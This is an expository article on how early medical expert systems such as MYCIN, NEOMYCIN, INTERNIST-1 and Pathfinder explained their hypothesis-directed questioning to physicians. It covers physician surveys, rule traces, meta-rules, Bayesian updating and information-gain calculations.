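# Problem-solving hierarchies as a way to explain hypothesis-directed diagnosis in early medical expert systems

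## Computer diagnosis in the 1970s and 1980s and why physicians asked for reasons

In computer-aided medical diagnosis, a problem-solving hierarchy is a tree of disease groups that a program can use to break a diagnosis into a series of smaller choices. The groups come from physicians, who often think in broad terms such as "benign" and "malignant" before they settle on a particular disease. In *The Use of a Heuristic Problem-Solving Hierarchy* (1986), Horvitz, Heckerman and colleagues proposed the method for Pathfinder, a program that helps pathologists identify diseases of the lymph nodes. Pathfinder chose its questions by a calculation that physicians found hard to follow, and its builders wanted a simple way to justify each question.

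### Expert systems and the Bayesian programs before them

Pathfinder is an expert system, a program that gives advice in a narrow field using knowledge collected from human experts. Henrion, Breese and Horvitz (1991), in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, require only that such a program perform about as well as a human expert in its field, or better. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, also require that people can understand the program and easily add new knowledge to it. They had built MYCIN, which advised on bacterial infections, and they describe an expert system as having two main parts, a knowledge base of facts and associations about the subject and an inference engine that applies them to the case at hand.

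Much of the knowledge consists of heuristics, rules of judgement that often work but are not guaranteed to. Buchanan and Shortliffe give the example of opening a safe with three dials. An algorithm that tries every combination will eventually open it, but listening for the tumblers to drop, which is a heuristic, is usually much faster.

The medical programs of the 1960s and early 1970s used Bayes's theorem to calculate the probability of each disease, given the physician's findings, from how common the disease is and how often it produces each finding. According to *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992), Ledley and Lusted had proposed a simplified form of this method for medicine in 1959. The simplification was unavoidable. With ten diseases and twenty findings, each either present or absent, a program needs more than a billion probabilities if a patient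 may have any combination of the diseases and any finding may depend on any other. So the builders assumed that each patient has exactly one of the diseases, and that once the disease is known, one finding gives no further information about another. Under these assumptions, the same ten diseases and twenty findings need 200 conditional probabilities and nine disease frequencies.

This crude approach worked well on small problems. Henrion and colleagues report that de Dombal's program for acute abdominal pain averaged over 90 percent correct diagnoses, while expert physicians averaged 65 to 80 percent. Yet enthusiasm faded in the early 1970s. Critics objected that the programs covered unrealistically small fields and that the independence assumption would reduce accuracy more as the fields grew. One group found that accuracy fell markedly as the number of findings rose, and attributed the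 fall to that assumption. The programs were also awkward to use, and nobody had given much thought to how they would fit into a physician's working day. Henrion and colleagues conclude that better diagnosis alone was not enough to win acceptance.

Another complaint was that numerical inference looked nothing like the informal, qualitative way people reason, so users could not easily see where a result came from or decide whether to trust it. Artificial intelligence researchers offered an attractive alternative, a knowledge base of if-then rules that a physician could read and dispute. These readable rules were the main practical difference between the rule-based expert systems of the 1970s and their Bayesian predecessors. Expert systems could also use probability, as Pathfinder eventually did, taking its probabilities from an expert's judgements.

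### How physicians reach a diagnosis

Psychologists were studying medical reasoning in the same years. The landmark work is *Medical Problem Solving* (Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka, 1978). Researchers in this tradition watched physicians and students think aloud while they interviewed standardized patients, people trained to present the same case each time. According to *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* (Schmidt and Mamede, 2020), these researchers found that physicians form one or a few hypotheses early in the encounter and then gather information to confirm or refute them. Designers of medical programs drew on *Medical Problem Solving* and on another 1978 study of clinical problem solving, by Kassirer and Gorry.

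Psychologists call this the hypothetico-deductive method. Writers on expert systems also call it hypothesis-directed reasoning, because the physician chooses the next question based on the diseases under consideration. Those diseases make up the differential diagnosis, a list of diseases that could explain the observations so far, usually in order of likelihood.

Heckerman and colleagues describe the method in pathology as a cycle. The pathologist examines a tissue section under the microscope and notes its features. A feature is anything the pathologist can observe or test that has two or more possible values. For example, necrosis, the death of tissue, may be absent, present or prominent. The pathologist then draws up a differential diagnosis from these observations, decides which further features or costly tests would narrow it, and repeats the cycle. The cycle ends when one disease remains,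 when nothing useful is left to observe, or when another observation would cost more than it is worth.

A diagnostic mistake can do great harm. Mononucleosis, a benign infection, can resemble Hodgkin's disease, which is malignant. A pathologist who mistakes Hodgkin's disease for mononucleosis delays treatment that might save the patient's life, while one who makes the opposite mistake exposes the patient to painful and debilitating therapy for no reason.

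Experts use the hypothetico-deductive method, but the research doesn't support the conclusion that a program should therefore copy it, because knowledge of diseases mattered more than the procedure. Schmidt and Mamede report that medical students used the same method and that experts differed in the quality of their hypotheses. Success on one case did not predict success on another, even within a specialty. Sprafka, in *The Effect of Hypothesis Generation and Verbalization*, a doctoral dissertation at Michigan State University, found that it made little difference how early people formed their first hypothesis or how many they formed. On one of the problems, the people with low scores had either never thought of the correct disease or had dropped it.

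Physicians don't always reason this way either. Elstein and Schwartz later wrote in *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making* (2002) that clinicians solve easy cases by recognising a pattern and need to generate and test hypotheses systematically only in difficult ones. *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care* (2026) reports only some evidence that some clinicians use this method in complex cases, and says that most diagnosis in primary care is intuitive.

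Reasoning through hypotheses doesn't make a program an expert, but it may let a physician follow how the program works, at least in hard cases, which are common in lymph-node pathology. Heckerman and colleagues cite a study of almost 9,000 cases of malignant lymphoma in which, for certain diseases, specialists had to change as many as 65 percent of the diagnoses made by general pathologists.

### What physicians asked of a program

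The best-known evidence that physicians wanted reasons is a questionnaire that Teach and Shortliffe (1981) reported in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*. Of the 146 physicians who answered it, 85 had registered for a tutorial on medical computing that Stanford University held in August 1980. The other 61 were the 41 percent who responded from a random sample of 149 Stanford clinical faculty and affiliated community physicians. Nearly half of the 146 had no experience with computers.

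The questionnaire covered which medical uses of computers the physicians would accept, what effects they expected consultation programs to have on medicine, and what such programs should be able to do. For the last topic, the physicians rated 15 statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement (−2) to strong agreement (+2), and the ability to explain decisions ranked highest.

| A consultation program should ... | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
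|---|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions to physicians | 1.42 | 0.80 |
| be portable and flexible, for use at any time and place | 1.14 | 0.81 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| display common sense | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 | 1.16 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 | 1.33 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 | 1.31 |
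| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 | 1.13 |

The statement about explanation had the smallest standard deviation of the 15, which means the physicians agreed about it more closely than about any other. They were more divided on whether a program should think as they do. Specialists and generalists, academics and private practitioners, and people with and without computing experience gave much the same answers to this part of the questionnaire. Half of the tutorial registrants filled it in again after the course. Their average demand had risen from 0.44 to 0.72, but the relative importance of the statements had not changed.

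Teach and Shortliffe concluded from this that physicians would reject a program that offered advice dogmatically, however accurate it was. The ratings don't fully support that conclusion. The statement about diagnosis was that a program should *never* be wrong, and a physician who disagrees with it is only declining to demand perfection. Physicians didn't have to choose between a more accurate program and one that explains itself better, so the ranking can't show how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation.

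The sample is a weakness too. More than half of it had signed up for a course on the subject, almost all of the registrants had academic ties, and most of the physicians in the random sample never replied. Teach and Shortliffe admit in a footnote that they cannot generalise with certainty to physicians across the country. On the next page they see no reason to expect a markedly different result from a national survey, but the caution in the footnote is safer to follow.

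The attitude survey shows clearly that physicians said they wanted explanations. Determining whether they would use a program that explained itself, or whether the explanations would improve their diagnoses, requires working programs and real cases rather than a survey.

### Three questions to put to a program

*Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991) distinguishes two meanings of "explanation" in this field. A diagnosis explains what the physician sees in the patient, while an explanation of reasoning accounts for what the program did. The physicians in the survey were asking for explanations of reasoning, and a physician using the program may want any of three kinds.

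Suppose a program has both mononucleosis and Hodgkin's disease on its list and asks about necrosis, and the physician asks why. A sufficient reply would name the diseases that the answer could help separate and say which of them each possible answer would favor.

A physician who asks why the program favours Hodgkin's disease wants to know which observations so far count for it, which count against it, and how heavily. Teach and Shortliffe's top-ranked statement is closest to this question because it concerns explaining *decisions* about diagnosis and treatment.

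*Why does it work in this order?* This is a question about strategy. The physician may accept that necrosis is relevant and still wonder why the program brings it up now, ahead of dozens of other features, or why it is trying to separate these two diseases when a broader question is still open. The survey covers this less directly. Its closest statements, on common sense and on simulating physicians' thought processes, drew milder and more divided support. But Teach and Shortliffe recommend that a program "seem reasonable" as it moves through a session, and they note that some researchers therefore wanted programs to follow the physician's own reasoning as closely as possible.

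The question about order is the hardest of the three for a hypothesis-directed program to answer. The other two have definite answers, such as a pair of diseases or a list of observations, but the order of the questions isn't recorded anywhere in the program's knowledge base. After every answer, Pathfinder revised the probabilities of all the diseases on its list, scored the features that the pathologist had not yet observed, and recommended the one with the best score. It looked only one question ahead, so it had no plan to display. An accurate explanation would have been that the recommended feature scored higher than the rest, and that its score was the sum of small contributions from many diseases. A physician can't easily check that explanation or learn anything from it.

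The Pathfinder project ran into this difficulty early. Stanford University and the University of Southern California began it together in 1983. Heckerman, Horvitz and Fagan worked at Stanford, and Nathwani, at USC, was the project's main expert on lymph-node pathology. These four wrote the 1986 paper. A later version of their program covered more than 60 diseases and more than 130 features, and at that size even a specialist would struggle to work out why the program had ranked one question above the others.

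## Explanations drawn from rules and stated strategies

When MYCIN asked a question, the physician could type WHY before answering. MYCIN then displayed a rule trace, an explanation that shows the if-then rules the program is using. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how MYCIN produced these traces.

### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

Each MYCIN rule joins a few conditions to a conclusion. Under Rule 9, for example, an organism is probably *Neisseria* if its Gram stain is negative and its shape is round. The rule's certainty factor of 0.8 is how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold. The rule language had only 60 building blocks, each with an English template, so MYCIN could translate any rule into English without anyone writing explanations by hand.

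MYCIN worked backwards from goals. To identify an organism, it tried the rules that draw conclusions about identity one by one. If a rule had a condition that MYCIN hadn't yet settled, settling it became a new goal with its own rules. When no rule could settle a goal, MYCIN asked the physician. It built a "history tree" of its goals and the rules it had tried for each, recording which rules had succeeded and why the others had failed.

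To identify an organism in one consultation, MYCIN tried Rule 3, which required the organism's general category. Rule 37 could supply the category, but applying it required knowing whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. MYCIN had no rule for inferring that, so it prompted the physician for the answer in question 15.

When the physician typed WHY, MYCIN showed that the answer to its question would help determine the organism's category, and it displayed Rule 37 in two parts. The first part listed three conditions it had already established: the organism was Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. In the second part, if the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, there was strong evidence that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. A second WHY moved one step up the history tree and showed that Rule 3 used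 the category to determine the organism's identity.

HOW moved down the tree instead. When the physician asked how MYCIN had established the organism's use of oxygen, the program cited Rule 27 and the certainty of the conclusion. For the Gram stain, it replied that the physician had given the result in answer to question 11.

Physicians could also ask about conclusions in ordinary English, which MYCIN interpreted with a dictionary of about 1,400 words and some 50 sentence patterns. When a physician asked how it knew that an organism was *E. coli*, MYCIN listed the three rules responsible and the cumulative certainty after each (0.47, 0.55 and 0.74), along with the physician's earlier suggestion of *E. coli*, at 0.3. It explained why it had ruled out streptococcus by naming the only rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus. That rule did not apply because it required a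 round organism and this one was a rod.

MYCIN could therefore explain why it requested a piece of information and why it favoured a conclusion. The method worked because the control scheme was so simple. MYCIN asked a question only to settle a condition in a rule for its current goal, so the chain of goals and rules was its reason for asking. However, Scott and colleagues held that printing the rules is enough only if they adequately show why the program acted.

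### What the rules left out

Clancey found that much was missing from MYCIN's rules when he tried to teach with them. GUIDON, a tutoring program running by early 1979, took medical students through MYCIN's cases and relied on that system's explanation facility. Clancey reported in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983) that the facility was surprisingly little help to students.

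The medical justification for a rule was often absent. One rule barred MYCIN from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but the rule included neither fact. MYCIN could therefore display the rule but not justify it. The justification matters in unusual cases, because a physician who knows that the rule protects a child's teeth can break it when the infection threatens the child's life. Even when Clancey's group asked physicians directly to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't.

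The diagnostic strategy was in the rules, but hidden in the order of their clauses. Rule 535 has five conditions, in this order:

1. The patient has meningitis.
2. There is only circumstantial evidence about the organism.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five conditions hold, the rule gives some evidence for pneumococcus or *E. coli*. MYCIN checked the conditions from first to last, so it established meningitis before considering bacterial meningitis. The order makes no logical difference, but it follows a strategy of working from general diseases to specific ones. The fourth condition stops MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. Only the fifth gives the physician a reason to think of these organisms in particular.

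MYCIN had no record of these different purposes. It couldn't explain why it considered meningitis before bacterial meningitis, and Clancey and Letsinger (1981) point out in *NEOMYCIN* that its knowledge base didn't contain the fact that pneumococcus is a bacterium. The same gap made GUIDON teach badly. In an exchange that Clancey (1986) calls pivotal in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, a student suggested *Neisseria* and gave the patient's age, 34, as evidence. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for that conclusion, although MYCIN had a rule linking *Neisseria* to ages between 15 and 55. Other conditions in the rule were still unsettled, and GUIDON couldn't tell which condition expressed the medical association.

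The order of MYCIN's rules reflected no strategy that an explanation could recover. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which its builders had entered them. In one consultation it asked about neurosurgery (relevant to *E. coli*), then crowded living conditions (*Neisseria*), then alcoholism (pneumococcus). The only truthful explanation for asking about crowding before alcoholism was that the crowding rule had a lower number.

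Clancey's evidence comes from building a tutor, and a student learning to diagnose needs more than a physician who wants advice on one patient. MYCIN also performed well without the knowledge Clancey found missing. But a physician also needs a rule's justification to judge whether it suits an unusual patient, and the order of the questions puzzles anyone who sits through a consultation.

Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into three kinds. *Support* is the medical justification for a rule. *Structure* is the organisation of diseases and findings into classes, such as common and unusual causes of meningitis. *Strategy* is the plan for deciding what to consider next.

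### Recovering the medical reasons

William Swartout worked on the problem of support with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but the therapeutic dose is close to the poisonous one, and some patients are more sensitive to it than others. The program checked for factors that raise sensitivity and reduced the dose when it found them.

In 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask him their questions aloud. Some asked how it calculated a quantity, and others asked what one of its questions meant. They also asked for justifications, such as why it would lower the dose temporarily. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) reports that the program's explanation routines couldn't answer these requests for justification. When a user asked why it needed the calcium level, it gave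 a chain of goals: it was beginning therapy, which involved checking sensitivities, and it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. This reply has the same form as MYCIN's and doesn't explain what calcium has to do with digitalis.

The programmer knew the connection but did not need to put it in the program. Swartout (1983) compares this to a cook who follows a cake recipe without knowing what the baking powder does. His solution, XPLAIN, was to have a computer write the advisory program and record its reasons.

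The input consisted of two bodies of knowledge, the *domain model* and the *domain principles*. The domain model held medical facts, mostly about causes. For instance, low potassium, high calcium and extra digitalis all increase the heart's "automaticity", the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its normal pacemaker, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of rhythm. The domain principles held general methods. One was to reduce the dose of a drug if the patient has a finding that causes the same dangerous change as an increased level of the drug.

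The automatic programmer started from the goal of administering digitalis and broke it into smaller goals. For the goal of anticipating toxicity, it searched the domain model for findings that fitted the principle. It found low potassium and high calcium, and wrote a step for each. It kept breaking goals down until it reached basic operations, such as multiplying two numbers. It saved the whole tree of goals, along with the principles and facts it had used at each point.

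The finished program could then explain its request for the potassium level by assembling text from that record. It first named the higher goal, anticipating digitalis toxicity. It then gave the causal facts that had matched the principle, namely that low potassium and extra digitalis both increase automaticity, which may lead to fibrillation. It ended with the method, reducing the dose if potassium was low. When the user then asked about calcium, the program gave a shorter explanation that compared calcium with potassium.

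This is a much better answer than a chain of goals, because a physician can check it against what they know about the heart. But XPLAIN did not address users' confusion about what a question meant, and it could not explain the basic operations. The causal links also contained no numbers, so XPLAIN prompted the developer for any number the program needed. The causal record could therefore justify reducing the dose but not the size of the reduction. The explanation also gives a reason to ask about potassium, but no reason to ask about it before calcium.

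### Writing the strategy down

An expert system can make its order of reasoning visible by building that order into the way it organises diseases. MDX, a diagnostic program from Ohio State University, did this with a tree that runs from general categories to particular diseases. Chandrasekaran's *Towards a Taxonomy Of Problem Solving Types* describes each node as a "specialist" with its own small set of rules for confirming or excluding one category. For example, a high level of a certain liver enzyme adds a set amount of evidence for cholestasis, a blockage in the flow of bile.

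MDX used a procedure that Chandrasekaran calls "establish-refine". It started at the top of the tree by establishing that the patient had some disease, then tried the branches below, such as liver disease and heart disease. If there was enough evidence for liver disease, MDX established that node and moved on to hepatitis and jaundice. If MDX rejected heart disease, it also rejected every disease under that node without running their rules. It could suspend a node when there was too little data to decide.

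Chandrasekaran writes about the organisation of knowledge rather than about explanation, but a program could use its path through the tree to explain its reasoning in a way MYCIN could not. It could report that it had established liver disease from certain findings and was therefore considering hepatitis. The nodes contain the medical rules, but a reader can still see the strategy, because the tree shows which diseases fall under which and every node follows the same procedure. MYCIN's rule authors had left both the hierarchy and the strategy implicit in the order of each rule's conditions.

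A path of this kind explains the order in which MDX considered diseases. It doesn't explain the order of questions, because Chandrasekaran assumes in his account that all obtainable data are already available. He leaves aside how to choose further tests, which was the choice Pathfinder's users found hard to follow.

Clancey and Letsinger also doubted that working from the top down would work for a wide range of medical problems. The first findings usually suggest a disease in the middle of the tree. For example, a stiff neck and a headache suggest meningitis before the physician has considered infection in general. The physician then moves up the tree to consider whether the problem might instead be an injury or a cancer, and only afterwards refines the diagnosis. MYCIN avoided this difficulty because its user had thought of meningitis before consulting it.

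They therefore rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, which starts from the patient's complaints and keeps a changing differential diagnosis. Its medical rules, tree of diseases and descriptions of disease processes are separate from its strategy, which consists of *meta-rules*, rules about what to do next. One meta-rule, in the task "group and differentiate", applies when two diseases on the differential differ in some feature of the disease process, such as its location or duration. It makes NEOMYCIN ask a question that separates the two kinds of process. Pathfinder later used the groups of diseases in its hierarchy in a similar way.

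Davis had already added meta-rules to MYCIN, but they were tied to particular diseases. One was to try rules about Enterobacteriaceae before rules about another class of bacteria when the patient had a pelvic abscess. Clancey observed that the underlying principle, to consider common causes first, was not stated anywhere. NEOMYCIN's meta-rules state such principles in general terms. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) reports that NEOMYCIN had 74 meta-rules, arranged under 30 tasks, and that none of the meta-rules mentioned medicine.

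The explanations came from a log. Each time NEOMYCIN began a task, it recorded what the task was about and which meta-rule had called for it. When the user typed WHY, the program named the task and gave the condition that had made the meta-rule apply, filling in the details of the case. Hasling and colleagues show this with a 42-year-old patient who complains of headache, stiff neck and nausea:

| NEOMYCIN asks about | Task it names | Reason it gives |
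|---|---|---|
| severity of the headache | characterise the latest finding and develop the differential | severity is a characteristic feature of headache |
| fever | decide whether the patient has an infection | fever is strongly associated with infection |
| past granulomas, a kind of inflamed nodule | decide whether the patient has tuberculosis | such a history makes tuberculosis more likely |

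The questions about fever and granulomas came from the same general task, testing a hypothesis, but from different meta-rules, one for strong associations and one for moderate evidence. The user could also ask for the general form of an explanation without the patient's details. HOW listed what the program had done towards a task, what it was doing and, in some cases, what it would do next.

Of the programs discussed here, NEOMYCIN came closest to explaining the order of its questions. It could display its current goal, such as completing the patient's history or pursuing a hypothesis of tuberculosis, which helped users understand the next question. Its builders had to be strict about how they wrote the program, because the log omitted any decision left inside an ordinary function or a chain of medical rules. They eventually rewrote two of MYCIN's basic functions as tasks and meta-rules so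 that the log would include those decisions.

The problem of explaining order also applied to NEOMYCIN's meta-rules. The program tried them in a fixed sequence, and Hasling and colleagues list explaining that sequence and justifying the meta-rules as future work. Clancey admits that the meta-rules for choosing evidence about a disease were in an arbitrary order, because his group had no theory of whether to ask first about, for example, an enabling cause or the disease's most likely sign. In trials, Hasling and colleagues also found that users needed to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate the strategic explanations.

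### Choices that nobody wrote down

People wrote MYCIN's rules, XPLAIN's principles, MDX's tree and NEOMYCIN's meta-rules. Each program could explain a choice to the extent that someone had written down the reason in a form the program could retrieve. Strategies encoded as numbers were already hard to explain this way. Clancey notes that many medical programs, including CENTAUR, a lung disease program, asked first for whatever finding carried the most weight for the disease under consideration. He gives a clearer example from outside medicine, Stefik's MOLGEN, which planned laboratory experiments in genetics. MOLGEN used a sensible strategy, sketching an abstract plan before refining it, but Stefik had encoded the strategy as numerical priorities. An explanation system for MOLGEN could only have reported that one task came before another because it had a higher priority.

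Clancey recommended replacing such numbers with descriptions of whatever had produced them. That could work for MOLGEN, because Stefik had a reason for each priority and could have written it down. But nobody assigned Pathfinder's scores. The program recalculated them after every answer, and the best question for one patient might be a poor one for the next. Its builders could have written an accurate general meta-rule to ask whichever question should narrow the differential most. But the rule would have been the same for every question, so a physician could not have learned from it why Pathfinder had asked about necrosis in particular.

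## How a hypothesis-directed program chooses its next question

Pathfinder's builders took their approach to questioning from INTERNIST-1. After each batch of answers, INTERNIST-1 compared the leading diseases and changed its style of questioning according to how close their scores were. Harry Pople, a computer scientist, and Jack Myers, a physician, developed it at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1970s to cover all of internal medicine. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, report that the program's knowledge base had taken 15 person-years to build and contained over 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings.

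### Points and competitors in INTERNIST-1

Each disease had a list of findings, and each finding on the list had two ratings. Its *evoking strength* was how strongly the finding suggested that disease, and its *frequency* was how often patients with the disease had it. A finding also had an *import*, the same for every disease, which was how much it needed explaining. The builders set these ratings by judgement after reviewing the literature and consulting clinicians, because true statistics seldom existed. INTERNIST-1 converted the ratings into points and added them up for each disease:

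| Rating | Finding present and on the disease's list (evoking strength) | Finding on the list but absent (frequency) | Finding present but not on the list (import) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

Many diseases cause fever, so its evoking strength for alcoholic hepatitis is 0, and a fever adds only one point to the disease's score. But fever has a frequency of 4 in alcoholic hepatitis, so its absence subtracts 15 points.

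A patient in internal medicine may have several diseases at once, so the program also had to work out which diseases were competitors. It treated two diseases as competitors if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them explained alone. It accepted the top-scoring disease, whatever its score, once that disease led its nearest competitor by 90 points, slightly more than the 80 points for a finding that occurs in only one disease.

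When the lead was smaller, INTERNIST-1 asked questions in one of three modes:

- *Pursuing*, if the nearest competitor was 46 to 89 points behind. It asked about findings with high evoking strengths for the leading disease, hoping to confirm it.
- *Discriminating*, if two to four diseases were within 45 points of the lead. It asked the questions that should spread their scores furthest apart.
- *Ruling out*, if five or more were within 45 points. It asked about findings that are frequent in the contenders, expecting some negative answers to eliminate a few of them.

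In every mode, the program asked all the useful questions about the patient's history before moving on to the physical examination and then to laboratory tests.

Miller and colleagues show INTERNIST-1 working on a published case from 1969, a woman over 55 with jaundice and a swollen abdomen. After reading the findings, the program printed the word "discriminate" and the names of two liver diseases, chronic active hepatitis and primary biliary cirrhosis. It then asked about the fats in her blood. The printed line shows which diseases the question should separate, but not which disease each result would favour. According to an introduction to a reprint of the paper, the program needed improvements before physicians could use it on patients, including the ability to explain its "thinking".

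Pople (1982), in *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems*, argued that the hardest part of a difficult diagnosis is working out which diseases to compare. INTERNIST-1 built a new set of competing diseases for each patient, and in complex cases it often began with an inappropriate set and spent a long time on it. Clinicians shown one of these sets could often name the problem and knew how to investigate it, but the program had neither the name nor the advice. Its hierarchy of disease categories allowed each disease only one place, so the category for blocked bile flow left out alcoholic hepatitis, which sometimes blocks it too. For a successor, CADUCEUS, Pople planned to let a disease belong to several categories and to combine the categories with a network of causes. The program could then settle broad questions long before it had enough evidence to name the disease.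 An enlarged liver, for example, would establish that the problem involved the liver or bile ducts.

### Pathfinder's change of method

This problem was easier for Pathfinder because two diseases almost never occur in the same part of the same lymph node. The program could start with one fixed list of diseases and treat them all as competing hypotheses. Even so, its builders' first attempt at choosing questions failed.

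That first version was a set of if-then rules with no way to represent uncertainty. Heckerman (1991), in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, explains that it chose questions by a fixed "depth-first" route, following one branch of the rules to its end before starting the next, whatever the pathologist had already reported. Nathwani, the project's expert, grew frustrated because many of the questions were irrelevant to the diseases still under consideration. The team could have added MYCIN's certainty factors to deal with uncertainty, but these would not have changed the route. Heckerman and colleagues say they abandoned rules because of the irrelevant questions.

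The Pathfinder team then read the research on hypothetico-deductive reasoning and found programs that already worked this way. Gorry and Barnett had introduced the approach to computer diagnosis in 1968 under the name "sequential diagnosis", and INTERNIST-1 was a large recent example. The team modelled the next version of Pathfinder on INTERNIST-1. *Diagnostic Strategies in the Hypothesis-Directed PATHFINDER System* (Horvitz, Heckerman and colleagues, 1984) describes that version, including its strategies for selecting questions and methods for justifying them to the pathologist. The need to justify questions therefore arose as soon as the program began choosing them from the differential. These questions were more relevant but harder to explain than the next step on a fixed route.

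The team kept INTERNIST-1's cycle but not its scoring system, which had no theoretical foundation. They considered fuzzy logic, a method for reasoning with vague terms, but rejected it because pathologists didn't agree on what the terms meant. One expert called Sternberg-Reed cells, the abnormal cells typical of Hodgkin's disease, "rare" if there were one to five in four square centimetres of tissue, while another allowed up to ten. Four specialists therefore agreed on a precise definition for each value of each feature, and where they couldn't agree, Nathwani decided. The team next tried the Dempster–Shafer theory, which assigns degrees of support to sets of hypotheses, and then reinterpreted the same numbers as probabilities. They didn't tell Nathwani about the switch, but he exclaimed at how much the diagnoses had improved.

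The papers number the versions differently. Heckerman counts four: one based on rules (I), one used to experiment with different scoring methods (II), one with newly assessed probabilities and independent features (III), and one that represents dependencies between features (IV). In 1992, Heckerman and colleagues called the latest version, which they had combined with a commercial system, "Pathfinder II". The program's size also varies between papers. Heckerman's 1988 study, *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, has the shortest list of diseases, and *Update on the Pathfinder Project* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1989) gives round numbers.

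| Source | Diseases | Features |
|---|---|---|
| *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, 1988 | 51 | over 100 microscopic, over 30 other |
| Heckerman and colleagues, 1989 | about 60 | about 100 |
| Heckerman, 1991, version III | 60 | 112 |
| Heckerman, 1991, version IV | 63 | 108 |
| Heckerman and colleagues, 1992 | over 60 | over 130 |

Most of the difference in diseases between the 1988 and 1992 lists comes from ten metastatic diseases that only the 1992 list includes. Version IV has three more diseases than version III because its builders split three diseases into two subtypes each. It has fewer features mainly because they merged several groups of closely related features.

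### From observations to a differential

Heckerman illustrates the cycle with a case run on the 1991 version of Pathfinder. The pathologist reports that follicles, which are round clusters of immune cells, fill more than 90 percent of the tissue section, and Pathfinder revises its list of diseases. The pathologist adds that the follicles are packed back to back and have a marked polarity, then asks what to look at next. Pathfinder displays four features, with monocytoid cells, a type of white blood cell, at the top. When the pathologist reports that these are prominent, only the early phase of AIDS remains on the list. The pathologist could have ignored the recommendation and reported something else, since the program offers its questions only on request.

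To revise the list, the versions with independent features used the simplified form of Bayes's theorem that Ledley and Lusted had proposed. If the pathologist has made observations $f_1$ to $f_q$, the probability of disease $d_k$ is

$$p(d_k \mid f_1,\dots,f_q)=\frac{p(d_k)\,p(f_1\mid d_k)\cdots p(f_q\mid d_k)}{\sum_{l} p(d_l)\,p(f_1\mid d_l)\cdots p(f_q\mid d_l)}$$

The numerator multiplies the disease's initial probability by the probability of each observation in patients who have it. The denominator adds up the same product for every disease on the list, so that the resulting probabilities sum to 1.

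Because the formula multiplies probabilities, a single zero eliminates a disease permanently. Nathwani at first assigned zero to observations that were unlikely but possible, and in early trials this made the program rule out the correct disease in more than a tenth of cases. He reassessed all the probabilities for version III.

The independence assumption often fails in lymph nodes. In certain diseases, for example, the sinuses (the channels between follicles) are much more likely to be partly or wholly destroyed when follicles are abundant. Version IV therefore grouped the features into small clusters, allowed features within a cluster to depend on one another, and multiplied probabilities only across clusters.

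### Choosing by information gain

Early versions of Pathfinder chose questions by their information content alone. The usual measure of uncertainty about which disease $D$ the patient has is the entropy, in bits:

$$H(D)=-\sum_k p(d_k)\log_2 p(d_k)$$

Entropy is zero when one disease is certain. It is 1 bit when two diseases are equally likely and 2 bits when four are. The information gain of a feature $f$ is the present entropy minus the average entropy after the pathologist observes it, with each possible value $v$ weighted by its probability:

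$$IG(f)=H(D)-\sum_v p(f=v)\,H(D\mid f=v)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that four diseases remain on the list, two benign (B1 and B2) and two malignant (M1 and M2), each with a probability of 0.25. The pathologist could look for either of two features. Feature X is always present in B1 and M1 and never in the other two. Feature Y is present in 90 percent of malignant cases and 10 percent of benign ones. Bayes's theorem gives these results:

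| Observation | B1 | B2 | M1 | M2 | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 bits |
| X present | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 bit |
| X absent | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 bit |
| Y present | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.469 bits |
| Y absent | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.469 bits |

X gains 1 bit and Y gains 0.531 bits, so the program recommends X. The calculation is right, since X always eliminates two of the four diseases and Y eliminates none. But a pathologist will probably want to know first whether the patient has cancer, and observing X doesn't help with that, because the probability of a malignant disease stays at 50 percent whatever the result.

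The program's choice of X over Y matters only if the pathologist stops after one observation. Checking both features gives the same list in either order, with an average of 0.469 bits of uncertainty left.

### Adding the cost of mistakes

Information gain does not account for differences in how serious each mistake is or how much each observation costs. Heckerman and colleagues use two errors in lymph-node diagnosis to show how much mistakes can differ. A patient with a viral infection who is misdiagnosed with cat-scratch disease takes unnecessary antibiotics for several weeks. A patient with Hodgkin's disease who is misdiagnosed with a viral infection goes without treatment that has a 90 percent chance of a cure. By the time major symptoms bring the patient back, that chance may have fallen below 20 percent.

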